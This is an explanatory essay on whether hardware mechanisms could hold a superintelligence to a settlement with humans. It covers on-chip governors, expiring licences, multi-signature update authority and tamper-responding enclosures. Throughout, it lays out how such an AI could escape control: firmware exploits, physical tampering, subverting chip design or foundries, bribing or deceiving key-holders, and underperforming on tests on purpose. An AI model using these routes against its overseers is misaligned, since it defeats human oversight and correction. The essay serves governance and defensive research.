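# Hardware Constraints as Enforcers Against a Superintelligence That Can Redesign Hardware

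## What a hardware guarantor would have to do

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), hardware enforcement means using physical devices to hold someone to a rule about computing. For example, a chip might count its own operations and stop at an agreed limit, or a sealed case might show an inspector that it has been opened. Most such proposals concern companies or states. A more ambitious version concerns a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Humans and the AI would agree on a settlement, a lasting division of power or resources between them, and devices would hold both sides to it. A device in that role is a non-agentic guarantor. It has no goals of its own, so nobody can bribe, threaten or persuade it.

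A constraint binds a party if that party cannot break, replace or avoid it without sacrificing more than it is willing to. A hardware guarantor might not bind a superintelligence, which could learn to redesign the device, influence the factory that makes it, or move its computing to machines without one.

### Why a promise is not enough

A guarantor is needed because of a problem that political scientists worked out for wars between states. War is destructive, so two rational sides should be able to find a division that leaves both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war, but at least one will have reason to break it and nobody can stop that side from doing so. He illustrates it with two gunslingers who would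 each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would like best of all to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because a dead man cannot retaliate.

A slower version arises when one side expects to grow stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a simple condition for it. Let Δ be the rise in the growing side's chance of winning a war, and d the fraction of the stakes that a war would destroy. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side does better to fight at once whenever Δ(1 − d) > d. The bargain fails when the coming shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by keeping the peace.

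Suppose, for illustration, that an AI would have a 20 per cent chance of defeating humanity today and a 70 per cent chance in a few years, and that a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If they fight today, humans can expect 64 per cent of the whole (0.8 × 0.8) and the AI 16 per cent, so both would prefer a permanent split of 75 per cent for humans and 25 per cent for the AI. But once the AI has its 70 per cent chance, it can expect 56 per cent from war and will no longer accept 25. Humans can then keep at most 44 per cent. They can foresee this, so on these numbers they should attack now and expect 64 per cent, even though both sides would do better with the permanent split.

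Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, and that the mistrust comes from the situation, whatever the other side's motives. Nobody in the example is greedy or misinformed. He adds that the rising side may gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since that can prevent the attack. A hardware limit on an AI's growth would be such a concession, so the AI would have its own reason to want one.

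In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to humans and AI, and expects bargains between them to be unusually fragile. AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and an AI may come to improve itself. Jumps are the worst case, because a gradual shift leaves room to adjust the terms step by step. Goldstein limits the argument to AI of roughly human-level power. When one side is vastly stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting and the model no longer applies; he compares this to people stepping on ant-hills. This limit makes the guarantor's job harder, because the parties would have to sign while the AI still had something to lose by fighting, and the terms would have to hold even after it became vastly stronger.

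*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is pessimistic about that second period. It argues that humans cannot punish a superintelligence for breaking its promises, so the AI has no practical reason to keep them. Even a sincere commitment would not help, since humans could not tell it from a false or mistaken one. Thompson (2025), an economist, disputes that a superintelligence would be ruthless just because humans cannot punish it. In his model, a superintelligence with rivals holds back because humans can flee to them, and one without rivals holds back because it has a stake in what humans produce. This may well be right as long as human output is worth something to the AI. But such restraint lets the stronger party choose the terms and change them when its interests change, and a settlement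 is supposed to remove that uncertainty.

### Outside guarantors

Among humans, the usual remedy is a third party. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) found that negotiation resolved 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Enemies in civil wars could often agree. Of the 41 civil wars in the study, 17 reached formal peace talks, and 94 per cent of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire. The obstacle was carrying out the agreement. States can sign a treaty and keep their armies behind their own borders, but the two sides of a civil war must merge into one country and give up their separate forces when no neutral police exist to protect either. Talks always succeeded when an outside power guaranteed the terms and usually failed otherwise.

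Forty-one wars are a small sample, and Walter adds that a guarantee works only where the fighters already want to stop fighting. Her later book *Committing to Peace* extends the data to 1992 and again finds few settlements without active outsiders. A reply to her, *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, questions whether the guarantees have to be forceful. Still, civil war is the closer parallel for humans and AI, because they would share power grids, networks and factories, with no border to retreat behind.

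According to Walter, a believable guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the promise, the will to punish whichever side cheats, strength at least equal to that of the parties, and a costly way to show its resolve, such as troops already in place. Ethiopia could guarantee a peace in Sudan because it was much stronger than Sudan. No state has that advantage over a superintelligence. A second superintelligence might, but humans would then need a guarantee against that one too.

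Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes the same gap in deals between great powers such as the United States and China. No higher power can enforce such deals, and everyone would try to capture any enforcer strong enough to be credible. The essay presents one solution as promising, a jointly built force controlled by AI systems whose motives both sides could verify. This solution is much less promising for deals between humans and a superintelligence, because humans cannot yet verify an AI's motives.

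### A device as the third party

A hardware guarantor is appealing because it has no motives to verify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding security hardware to AI chips "to act as a trusted third party". It starts from the premise that rival states would accept a neutral inspector if one existed, but that no person or institution has the trust of all the major powers. The design, called flexHEG, puts the AI chip and a small supervising processor together in a protective case.

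Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an AI needs data, algorithms and computing hardware, and that hardware, such as chips, is the easiest of the three to put verifiable controls on because it is a physical object.

Proposals draw on four kinds of mechanism. An on-chip governor is circuitry on or beside an AI chip that measures the chip's work and can block it. A protective enclosure is either tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace for an inspector to find, or tamper-responding, meaning that it erases its keys or disables the chip when its sensors detect interference. In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant party a signed statement showing what it is and what software it runs. A kill switch physically stops hardware by cutting power, cutting connections or destroying parts.

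Some of these devices are much closer to ready than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties, such as on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, are the least mature. It cites one estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then four more years to be in enough chips.

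### Coverage, integrity and authority

A device can bind only if three conditions hold together, and each can fail while the other two are in perfect order.

Coverage is the share of all relevant computing hardware that carries the constraint. Even if every new AI chip had a flawless governor, under rules that nobody could change alone, the old chips would still work, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that they would run for years with few guarantees or none. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly estimate that it would take one to four years to get the hardware into all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stopped being useful for the most advanced work, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in all. This delay matters less to a regulator who worries only about the largest projects, and Petrie and colleagues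 concede that their scheme could govern only those. Against a superintelligence, how much coverage is enough depends on how little hardware it needs. Harack and colleagues plan for two developments that would make incomplete coverage a bigger problem: training spread over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and algorithms that get more out of each chip.

Integrity means that the device does what its agreed design specifies. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains counters that track its arithmetic operations. Suppose a treaty capped those operations and every chip in the world had such counters. The recorded count could still differ from the number of operations performed. Ansari considers such counters the weakest of the metering designs against a determined adversary, because engineers built them for debugging and the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level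 software) has access to them.

Authority is the power to change the device's rules, keys or firmware. If one party alone can issue a valid update that raises the limit, that party can remove the constraint even when the hardware is everywhere and works exactly as designed. In the flexHEG proposal, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set rules. Petrie and Aarne add that an update could also change the rules for accepting later updates, so a party that gains control once might keep it.

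The same conditions apply to the human side. Walter's guarantor punishes whichever party cheats, but most hardware proposals put the device on the AI's chips and give humans the keys. For the AI, this recreates the commitment problem, because humans who can tighten the rules at will cannot credibly promise not to. Goldstein observes that accepting an off-switch already means accepting a loss of power, which makes it unusually hard to bargain over. A two-sided guarantor would also have to protect what the AI received, for instance by reserving computing power that no human signature could withdraw.

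The flexHEG paper proposes something like this between states: a weaker state could hold irrevocable access to a stronger state's AI model, locked inside devices on the weaker state's territory. The tamper response would be separate from the supervising processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This approach is limited, though, because a device on a chip can block a computation but cannot make anyone supply the electricity to run one.

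### Signatures and chip-making

In practice, authority over a device depends on digital signatures. A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer's software reduces it to a short fingerprint and combines the fingerprint with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The scheme is safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time.

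Signatures protect orders that go into a chip and reports that come out of it. For orders, the manufacturer stores a public key in the chip, and new firmware takes effect only if its signature matches that key. A designer who wants several parties to consent can store several public keys and require a minimum number of signatures. For reports, the chip uses its own private key to sign statements about itself. That key and the small component that holds it form the root of trust, on which every other security claim of the device depends. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key produced it, but not that the key's holder was honest, that no thief had copied the key, or that the signed firmware does what its developers believe.

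The root of trust is a piece of silicon that somebody had to make. Engineers describe in code what a circuit should do, and design software turns the description into logic gates and then into a geometric layout. A mask maker writes each layer of the layout onto a mask, a plate that works like a photographic negative. The foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses light to print those patterns onto a disc of silicon one layer at a time, with etching and chemical treatment between layers. The chips are then cut apart, tested and packaged. In packaging, machines mount each chip in a housing, often next to its memory, and wire it to the outside. The chip commonly receives its secret key late in this process.

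Different firms do most of these jobs, and the product can depart from the agreed design at any stage. A hidden change to the circuit is called a hardware Trojan. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so nobody can compare the finished chip with its design by eye. Someone could also leave the governor out by diverting chips before they receive it. Petrie and Aarne note that this is harder when the governor shares a mask with the rest of the chip than when a later supplier adds it.

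### Four kinds of reach

Which of the three conditions is in danger depends on how much of this chain an AI can affect. Published threat analyses are of limited help because they focus on human adversaries. Ansari, for example, considers only companies, non-state groups and nation-states. Ansari recommends tamper evidence as the standard, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. Such evidence deters a state that will still face sanctions when the inspectors report, but it does much less to deter an AI that may by then be beyond anyone's power to punish.

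An AI with the least reach merely runs on the chip, like any customer's program, using circuits it did not choose. It could escape the chip's constraints by exploiting a flaw in the device's logic or firmware. Petrie and Aarne treat such attacks as a separate danger because they scale, as a flaw in one device is usually present in every device of the same model.

Physical access is harder for the AI to get, but it might do so through robots or through people it pays or deceives. Enclosures are meant to protect against this, and they help partly by making the attacker repeat the work on each machine.

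An AI that influences a device's design can weaken the device before any are built. Under the flexHEG proposal, software-engineering AIs would write the frameworks for checking claims about computations, and at least as much computing power would go to other AIs that look for faults. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that an AI clever enough to build robust safeguards is clever enough to make them easy to bypass later. Checks by other AIs answer this objection only if those AIs are competent and do not share the designer's interest in a weak result. Another answer is to require a mathematical proof that the circuit meets its specification.

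The AI's reach would be greatest if it could influence manufacturing or change the kind of hardware it runs on. A foundry under its influence could alter the governed chips or make ungoverned ones. The AI might also move to another compute substrate, meaning any physical system that can carry out computation, from silicon to living neurons. Petrie and colleagues accept a version of this limit for human parties. They write that a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the device, so even enforced rules could not bind every participant permanently. An AI with the same access to factories could escape the rules in the same way.

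## On-chip governors and who can change their rules

Engineers have proposed putting governors in thousands of places across an AI chip, in one processor at its entrance, or in counters the chip already has. In each design, someone outside the chip issues permissions or sets the rule, and that person may be easier to defeat than the circuit.

### Thousands of small locks

The simplest rule is that a chip may work only while somebody keeps approving it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes enforcing this with thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, scattered across each chip. Each block does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right, and holds an allowance of operations it may still perform. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each licence and falls by one with each operation. When it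 runs out, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless.

To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser such as a regulator or a group of states. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce, and the owner feeds the licence back to the chip. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry and adds a fixed amount to the allowance. Each licence works for only one nonce, so the owner cannot use it twice. Petrie makes the chip stop by default because a command to stop might never reach a chip that its owner has hidden and kept offline.

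The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which Petrie converts to roughly 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 a tight limit, because smart cards and payment terminals use considerable extra circuitry to hide their power use and detect interference. But even blocks five times as large would take up only 2.5 per cent of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

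Under Petrie's design, a physical attacker must disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic beside them, then do the same on every other chip. In most computer security, by contrast, an attacker needs to find only one hole. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with about a billion dollars that is trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Ansari agrees that editing chips one by one is implausible at that scale, even for a state.

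This protection is much weaker against a fault that all the blocks share. A design error, a stolen signing key or a mathematical method of forging signatures would open every block at once, and a superintelligence would be well suited to finding one. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography and so would still work if every signature scheme failed. That block stores 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must contain the 50 that the nonce picks out. Five years of monthly licences would expose at most about half of the bits. Someone who had recorded all those licences would still have to guess about 25 bits, a modest barrier of some 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

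### What expiring licences can cap

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip like the H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform 10¹⁹ and would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the limit. If each licence covers 30 days of work at full speed, the run needs four licences per chip. An authoriser who discovers the run during the second month can withhold the third licence, and the chips will stop after 60 days at about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over half the limit.

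The weak point of this cap is the allowance that chips already hold. Thirty-day licences on 40,000 chips allow slightly more than 10²⁶ operations in total, so an owner who had just renewed them could finish the entire run in 29 days without further authorisation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report that leading developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s. To limit any overrun on 100,000 chips to 1 per cent of the run, the authoriser would have to issue licences that last less than three hours. Petrie and Aarne add that if the allowance measures use instead of time, an owner can save it up by leaving chips idle.

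A licence of this kind also limits only the total work a chip does. Petrie's blocks cannot distinguish one enormous training run from thousands of small, unrelated jobs, so the authoriser needs another way to find out what the chips are doing.

### A processor at the entrance

FlexHEG's supervising processor, called the guarantee processor, is meant to supply that information. In the most secure version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through it. It can read the chip's memory, network traffic and power use. It can also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations to check that the chip performed the work it reported. For this, Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

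To enforce a limit on a single training run, the guarantee processors have to add up work across many chips. Each processor keeps a table of the chips that contributed to its data and how many operations each chip performed. It attaches this table to any data it sends, and the receiving processor merges the table with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.

The table prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each message carried only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. The table lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A table for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange. The guarantee processor blocks any operation that would take the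 total past the limit.

An owner could try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as fresh data. Petrie and Aarne would delay outside data, perhaps by three months, unless an auditor vouches for it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, someone who used this trick to reach 10²⁷ would need at least 30 months. That delay would ruin the plans of a company in a race, but it would matter much less to an AI that expected to exist for centuries.

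The design has other gaps. Petrie and colleagues concede that a developer could train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them outside the governed chips. They think a cautious limit would still work, because many small models should be less capable than one large one. The design also depends entirely on one processor, which needs a protective enclosure and must keep up with the chip. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100s would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own. Ansari notes that nobody has published the full overhead of sending all traffic through such a processor.

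*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) attributes part of the problem to putting the verifier on the chip it verifies. Making the verifier more secure may then require delaying or redesigning the whole AI chip, which the chipmaker has commercial reasons to resist. The alternative is to run the checks on separate hardware, which specialists can design for security alone.

### Counters that already exist

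The cheapest governor to build would use the H100's existing counters, which track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory use and traffic between chips, and add logic that compares the counts with a maximum set in a licence. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, the 116-day run in the earlier example would take almost 32 years. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

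The drawback is that anyone who takes over the chip's firmware may be able to falsify the count, and copying such an attack to another machine takes almost no effort. Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic rules, where data-centre operators cooperate, and a guarantee processor in an enclosure for treaties. For a settlement with a superintelligence, existing counters are the worst choice of the three, because such an AI would have its greatest advantage in software.

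### How ready the designs are

Ansari's April 2026 ratings range from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". On-chip metering, flexHEG's verifiable claims and Petrie's off-switches are all rated "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. A system that requires several parties to sign before a training run can start is rated "speculative". Remote disabling also needs further research, and Ansari calls it politically speculative because many states would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their chips.

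The development times that Ansari cites come from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. If leading firms had started work in April 2026, then by those estimates, enough chips would have governors between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. CNAS is fairly optimistic about the engineering because many products already contain the basic parts. An iPhone, for instance, refuses to install unauthorised applications. It is harder to make those parts withstand an attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. Governor hardware is scarce. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures power use in detail. Such measurements can help identify the type of work a chip is doing, but enforcing a treaty would require much more.

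### Why a governor can limit amounts but not harm

All three designs limit quantities, such as operations or time. People would rather forbid harm, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can recognise harm in every case.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. If somebody had a perfect harm-checker, they could take any program T and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so running the harm-checker on it would reveal whether T finishes. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

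Quantitative limits avoid the problem because enforcing them doesn't require predicting what a program will do. A governor can stop any program after 10²⁶ operations without determining what the program does or whether it would have finished on its own.

The theorem is less damaging than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate one might have a very small error rate. A governor could also be overcautious and run only programs already shown to be safe. The researchers object that this would exclude the open-ended work people want a superintelligence for, such as fighting epidemics and poverty. It would also be hard to get an AI to accept this restriction if it had bargained for computing power of its own.

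Petrie and colleagues describe a more ordinary limit that would remain even with excellent checkers. Harm often depends on what people do with a result after it leaves the chip. A program that searches software for security flaws may perform the same calculations whether its user wants to fix or exploit them.

### When AI finds the flaws

Such a program could also search the governor's firmware for flaws. AI models became much better at finding security flaws in 2026. In an interview for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a hardware-security expert said that whenever researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, a component built to protect secrets, they had broken its guarantees. This is one expert's recollection, not a survey, but those attackers were human, and a superintelligence would presumably be more capable.

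The standard defence is to make firmware updates compulsory. In CNAS's design, a security module stops the chip from working unless its firmware is up to date. Petrie and Aarne would write the oldest acceptable firmware version into each licence. An owner could then keep using a faulty version until the current licence expires, which with three-month licences could be up to three months after the fix is ready.

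Defenders can also use AI to search for flaws, and flexHEG's open designs would let anyone help. This could work well for small firmware, which has a limited number of flaws, because each repair removes one permanently. But a superintelligence has an easier task, because it needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed, and it has no reason to report what it finds.

Petrie's blocks avoid some of this danger because their public key and checking logic are part of the circuit, so an owner cannot overwrite them, but nobody can repair them either. If a thief copies the authoriser's private key, the thief can authorise any chip with the matching public key for the rest of that chip's working life. Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch.

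Faster discovery of flaws would also leave the people who approve repairs with more updates to sign and less time to study each one, and an AI might have written the code.

### Fixed rules and changeable rules

An AI that cannot break a governor can try to influence the people who hold the governor's keys, so the governor is only as reliable as those people. The AI might threaten or bribe them, or persuade them that a harmful update is an urgent repair.

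One solution is to fix the rules at the factory and destroy the keys, but the rules would soon become less effective. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, warn that better algorithms will make any fixed limit on operations outdated. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After five years, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a system that would have needed 3.2 × 10²⁷ at the start. A superintelligence might find such improvements much faster than people do and keep them secret.

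New hardware causes a similar problem. A rule that counts one kind of arithmetic may mean little on a chip that works differently. Even if the keys to current chips are destroyed, someone must still choose the rules for the next generation, so authority passes from the key-holders to whoever designs the new chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have an expert panel revise the limit regularly, adjusting it when tests showed that a model had reached a known level of performance with less computing power than before. This is sensible for ordinary regulation, but a superintelligence could mislead the panel by doing badly on the tests on purpose. Petrie and colleagues describe detecting deliberate underperformance as a very difficult open problem.

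### Requiring several signatures

If one key-holder is too easy to capture, the governor can require several to sign each update. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures to replace the whole system than to change a number within an agreed range.

Requiring more signatures to change the rules makes it harder for an AI to get them loosened but easier for it to block a new restriction. With seven key-holders and a threshold of five, an AI must win over five people to loosen the rules but only three to block a restriction. If all seven must sign, it needs seven to loosen the rules but only one to block a restriction. In general, if k of n signatures are enough to pass an update, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop it, so each signature added to the threshold reduces the number of refusals needed by one.

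*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG series, favours unanimity among a few major states. A state that the others could outvote would fear rules written against it, such as one that slowed the type of chip it mainly used. But unanimity also lets the state most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be.

Requiring several signatures helps most when the signers make mistakes independently. Suppose each of seven key-holders has a 20 per cent chance of believing a false case for an update. If they judge separately, the chance that at least five believe it is about 0.5 per cent. If all seven rely on the same AI-written analysis, the chance remains 20 per cent. A settlement would have to give the signers separate advisers and sources of evidence, which becomes harder as people become less able to check the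 subject for themselves.

### Letting the firmware expire

An AI gains less from blocking rule changes if chips stop working when their rules aren't renewed. In the basic flexHEG arrangement, each firmware version would expire after a set time, such as three months, and the chip would then lock unless its owner had installed a new version. An AI that persuaded one signer to block every new restriction would eventually cause its own chips to lock.

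However, that signer could then extort the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore proposes letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the existing firmware. After everyone had agreed on stricter rules, though, some signers might cheat by secretly extending the old version and using it in a hidden data centre. Chips could report which version they were running, but an owner might claim to have lost the ones running the old version. Another proposed remedy is to keep each signing key inside a device that numbers its signatures and does not produce two that conflict. The details of such a device still need research.

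Expiry also favours the humans in a settlement. They could cut off the AI's share of computing power by not renewing it, without breaking any rule that the device enforces. As a fallback, Petrie and colleagues suggest a minimum set of permissions that never expires, which they compare to a bill of rights. It might always allow small groups of chips to run anything, or allow programs that the authorities had approved in advance. This could guarantee an AI a basic supply of computing power that no signature could remove. The guarantee is credible because it is permanent, but that also means no one could reliably fix a mistake in it.

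### Rules about changing the rules

David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG, wanted the rules to limit how they could later be changed, so that no future group of key-holders could add, for instance, a requirement for chips to report on their users. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible, at least in early devices. It would need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update, and a formal language with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor".

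Here too, amounts are easier to check than intentions. A permanent layer could easily confirm that a new limit lay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, or that a year had passed since someone announced the change, but it could not reliably detect a hidden way round the limit in new code. A waiting period may be the most useful of these simple restrictions. It would give the other side time to respond before a bad change took effect, though it would not stop the change itself.

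Engineers could also restrict changes with a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never tighter. It would protect an AI from humans who wanted to take back what they had granted. But humans would have to start with very strict rules, and could never correct a concession that turned out to be dangerous.

### A key for the AI

The flexHEG papers give keys to states, companies and regulators, but a two-sided settlement could also give one to the AI. If nobody could reduce the AI's share of computing power without its signature, humans could credibly promise not to reduce it. The AI would then have less reason to attack the device.

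The main objection to giving an AI a veto over changes is that it could block repairs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a state that secretly learns to break the devices and then refuses to sign any further change, so that it alone escapes the rules. An AI could do the same, and it is more likely than any state to find a way to break the devices.

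Repairs and rule changes both arrive as new code, so a governor that allowed only repairs would have to check that the new firmware did everything the old one did apart from the flaw. Alfonseca and colleagues list a version of this question, whether two programs finish on exactly the same inputs, among those that no general method can answer. Engineers may be able to answer it for firmware that is small and simple enough, which is one reason to keep a governor small.

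An AI might also have trouble keeping its key secure. A state can lock its key in a vault under its own guard, but an AI might have to keep its key on computers that humans operate. The operators could copy the key and sign in the AI's name. The parties would also have to decide who inherits the key if the AI makes copies of itself or trains a successor.

A narrower key would give the AI a veto over a few numbers, such as its guaranteed share of computing power, and leave the rest of the firmware to humans. Humans could then repair the firmware without the AI's consent. But the human signers could also approve new code that stopped using those numbers without changing them.

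## Tamper-evident and tamper-responding enclosures

An AI that cannot get a governor's keys might attack the governor physically, for instance by cutting a wire or reading a secret out of memory. An enclosure meant to reveal or respond to such tampering could surround a chip, a server rack or a whole data centre.

### How an enclosure detects a break-in

Many enclosures have a mesh in their walls, a fine conducting track that winds back and forth so that a drill or blade is likely to hit it. A circuit inside keeps measuring the track's resistance, or its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), and a break changes the reading. The circuit needs a battery to keep working when someone unplugs the chip. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden changes of temperature. Several sensors could each trigger the tamper response, so an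 attacker could not disarm the enclosure by disabling one part.

A newer type of mesh can protect a key without a battery. Manufacturing makes each mesh slightly different, and a processor can turn these differences into a secret key. Such a mesh is a physical unclonable function, or PUF. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes an envelope 0.3 millimetres thick, with two layers of 16 copper electrodes that cross to form 256 small capacitors. A circuit measures 128 differences between the capacitors, and the processor uses these to compute a key that unlocks the device's other keys. A drill 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two electrodes. This removes about 80 of the estimated 560 bits of randomness in the measurements, and the processor then computes the wrong key.

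Heat changes the measurements too. Garb and colleagues measured values that typically differ from the average by about 2,200 points on their scale, and warming an enclosure from 20 to 60 °C shifted some of them by as much as 1,500. The processor has to correct for such shifts, but if it corrects too much, it will also cancel out the changes caused by drilling and produce the right key for an attacker. The team designed an error-correcting code to balance tolerating heat against detecting drilling. In simulations, an attacker who had drilled through the enclosure still had to do the equivalent of guessing a 100-bit secret, which is far beyond any practical search.

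AI chips make this balance harder to achieve. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, while O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. The cooling system has to carry the heat out without leaving an opening for tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it, or keeping the coolant in a sealed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall. Repairs are also difficult, because technicians should ideally never reopen the enclosure. A large enclosure might need spare chips inside to replace any that fail.

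### Erasing keys and blowing fuses

The mildest automatic response is to erase the chip's secret keys. The chip can then no longer sign statements about itself or decrypt stored data, such as an AI model the chip's owner wanted to steal. But the arithmetic circuits still work, so the owner might be able to run the chip without its governor.

To prevent this, designers could encrypt something the chip cannot work without, such as its firmware or calibration settings, with a key that depends on the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker. If many chips use the same firmware, one employee who leaked an unencrypted copy could defeat the protection on all of them. A PUF may also take seconds to measure, so Petrie and Aarne would pair it with active sensors that react in about a millisecond.

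A stronger response disables the chip permanently. Designers could use antifuses, tiny components that start disconnected and connect permanently under high voltage. They could spread thousands or millions of them across a chip that works only while particular ones are open. On detecting tampering, the enclosure would close them all. Antifuses must be designed into the chip, but engineers could add a capacitor to existing hardware to send a destructive surge through it. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive powder that burns the circuits when a small pulse ignites it. The enclosure should store the energy for any of these methods inside it, or an attacker could prevent the response by cutting the power.

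### What evidence can do without a response

A tamper-evident enclosure shows traces of tampering, which matter only if an inspector finds them and somebody then acts. A tamper-responding enclosure responds without anyone having to notice the tampering.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient when flexHEG only has to verify what a chip has already done. If a state reports that it kept a training run below a limit, inspectors can trust the record as long as the devices were intact when they made it. Promises about future use require tamper response, because otherwise the owner could remove the governor, accept being caught, and keep computing. Tamper response is therefore necessary for a chip that must refuse oversized training runs, and for most terms of a settlement.

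The choice also depends on whether the attacker minds being discovered. CNAS distinguishes covert adversaries, who will spend heavily but want to avoid detection, from open ones, who do not care whether they are detected. It treats tamper evidence as a feasible next step where inspectors can visit occasionally, with stronger protection to follow. An AI could switch from covert to open tampering once humans could no longer punish it.

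### How modules and seals have held up

The closest existing products are hardware security modules, which guard secret keys. An American certification scheme, FIPS 140, rates their physical defences, with level 4 the highest. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. This is only modestly reassuring, because the makers publish little about their defences and a state that had broken one would probably keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device.

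There is much more evidence about seals, the simpler devices that show whether someone has opened a door or container. A team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years attacking them. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added 198 seals to those the team had already assessed. By the time of *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006), the team had studied 244 designs closely, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards.

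The team defeated all 244 seals, removing each one and then replacing it or a counterfeit without leaving signs that an ordinary inspection would catch. One practised person using basic tools took 1.4 minutes on average, and half the seals took 43 seconds or less. Tools and supplies for the first attack on a design cost $78 on average, and each further attack cost 62 cents. According to *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* by Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), each extra dollar spent on a seal added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the attack.

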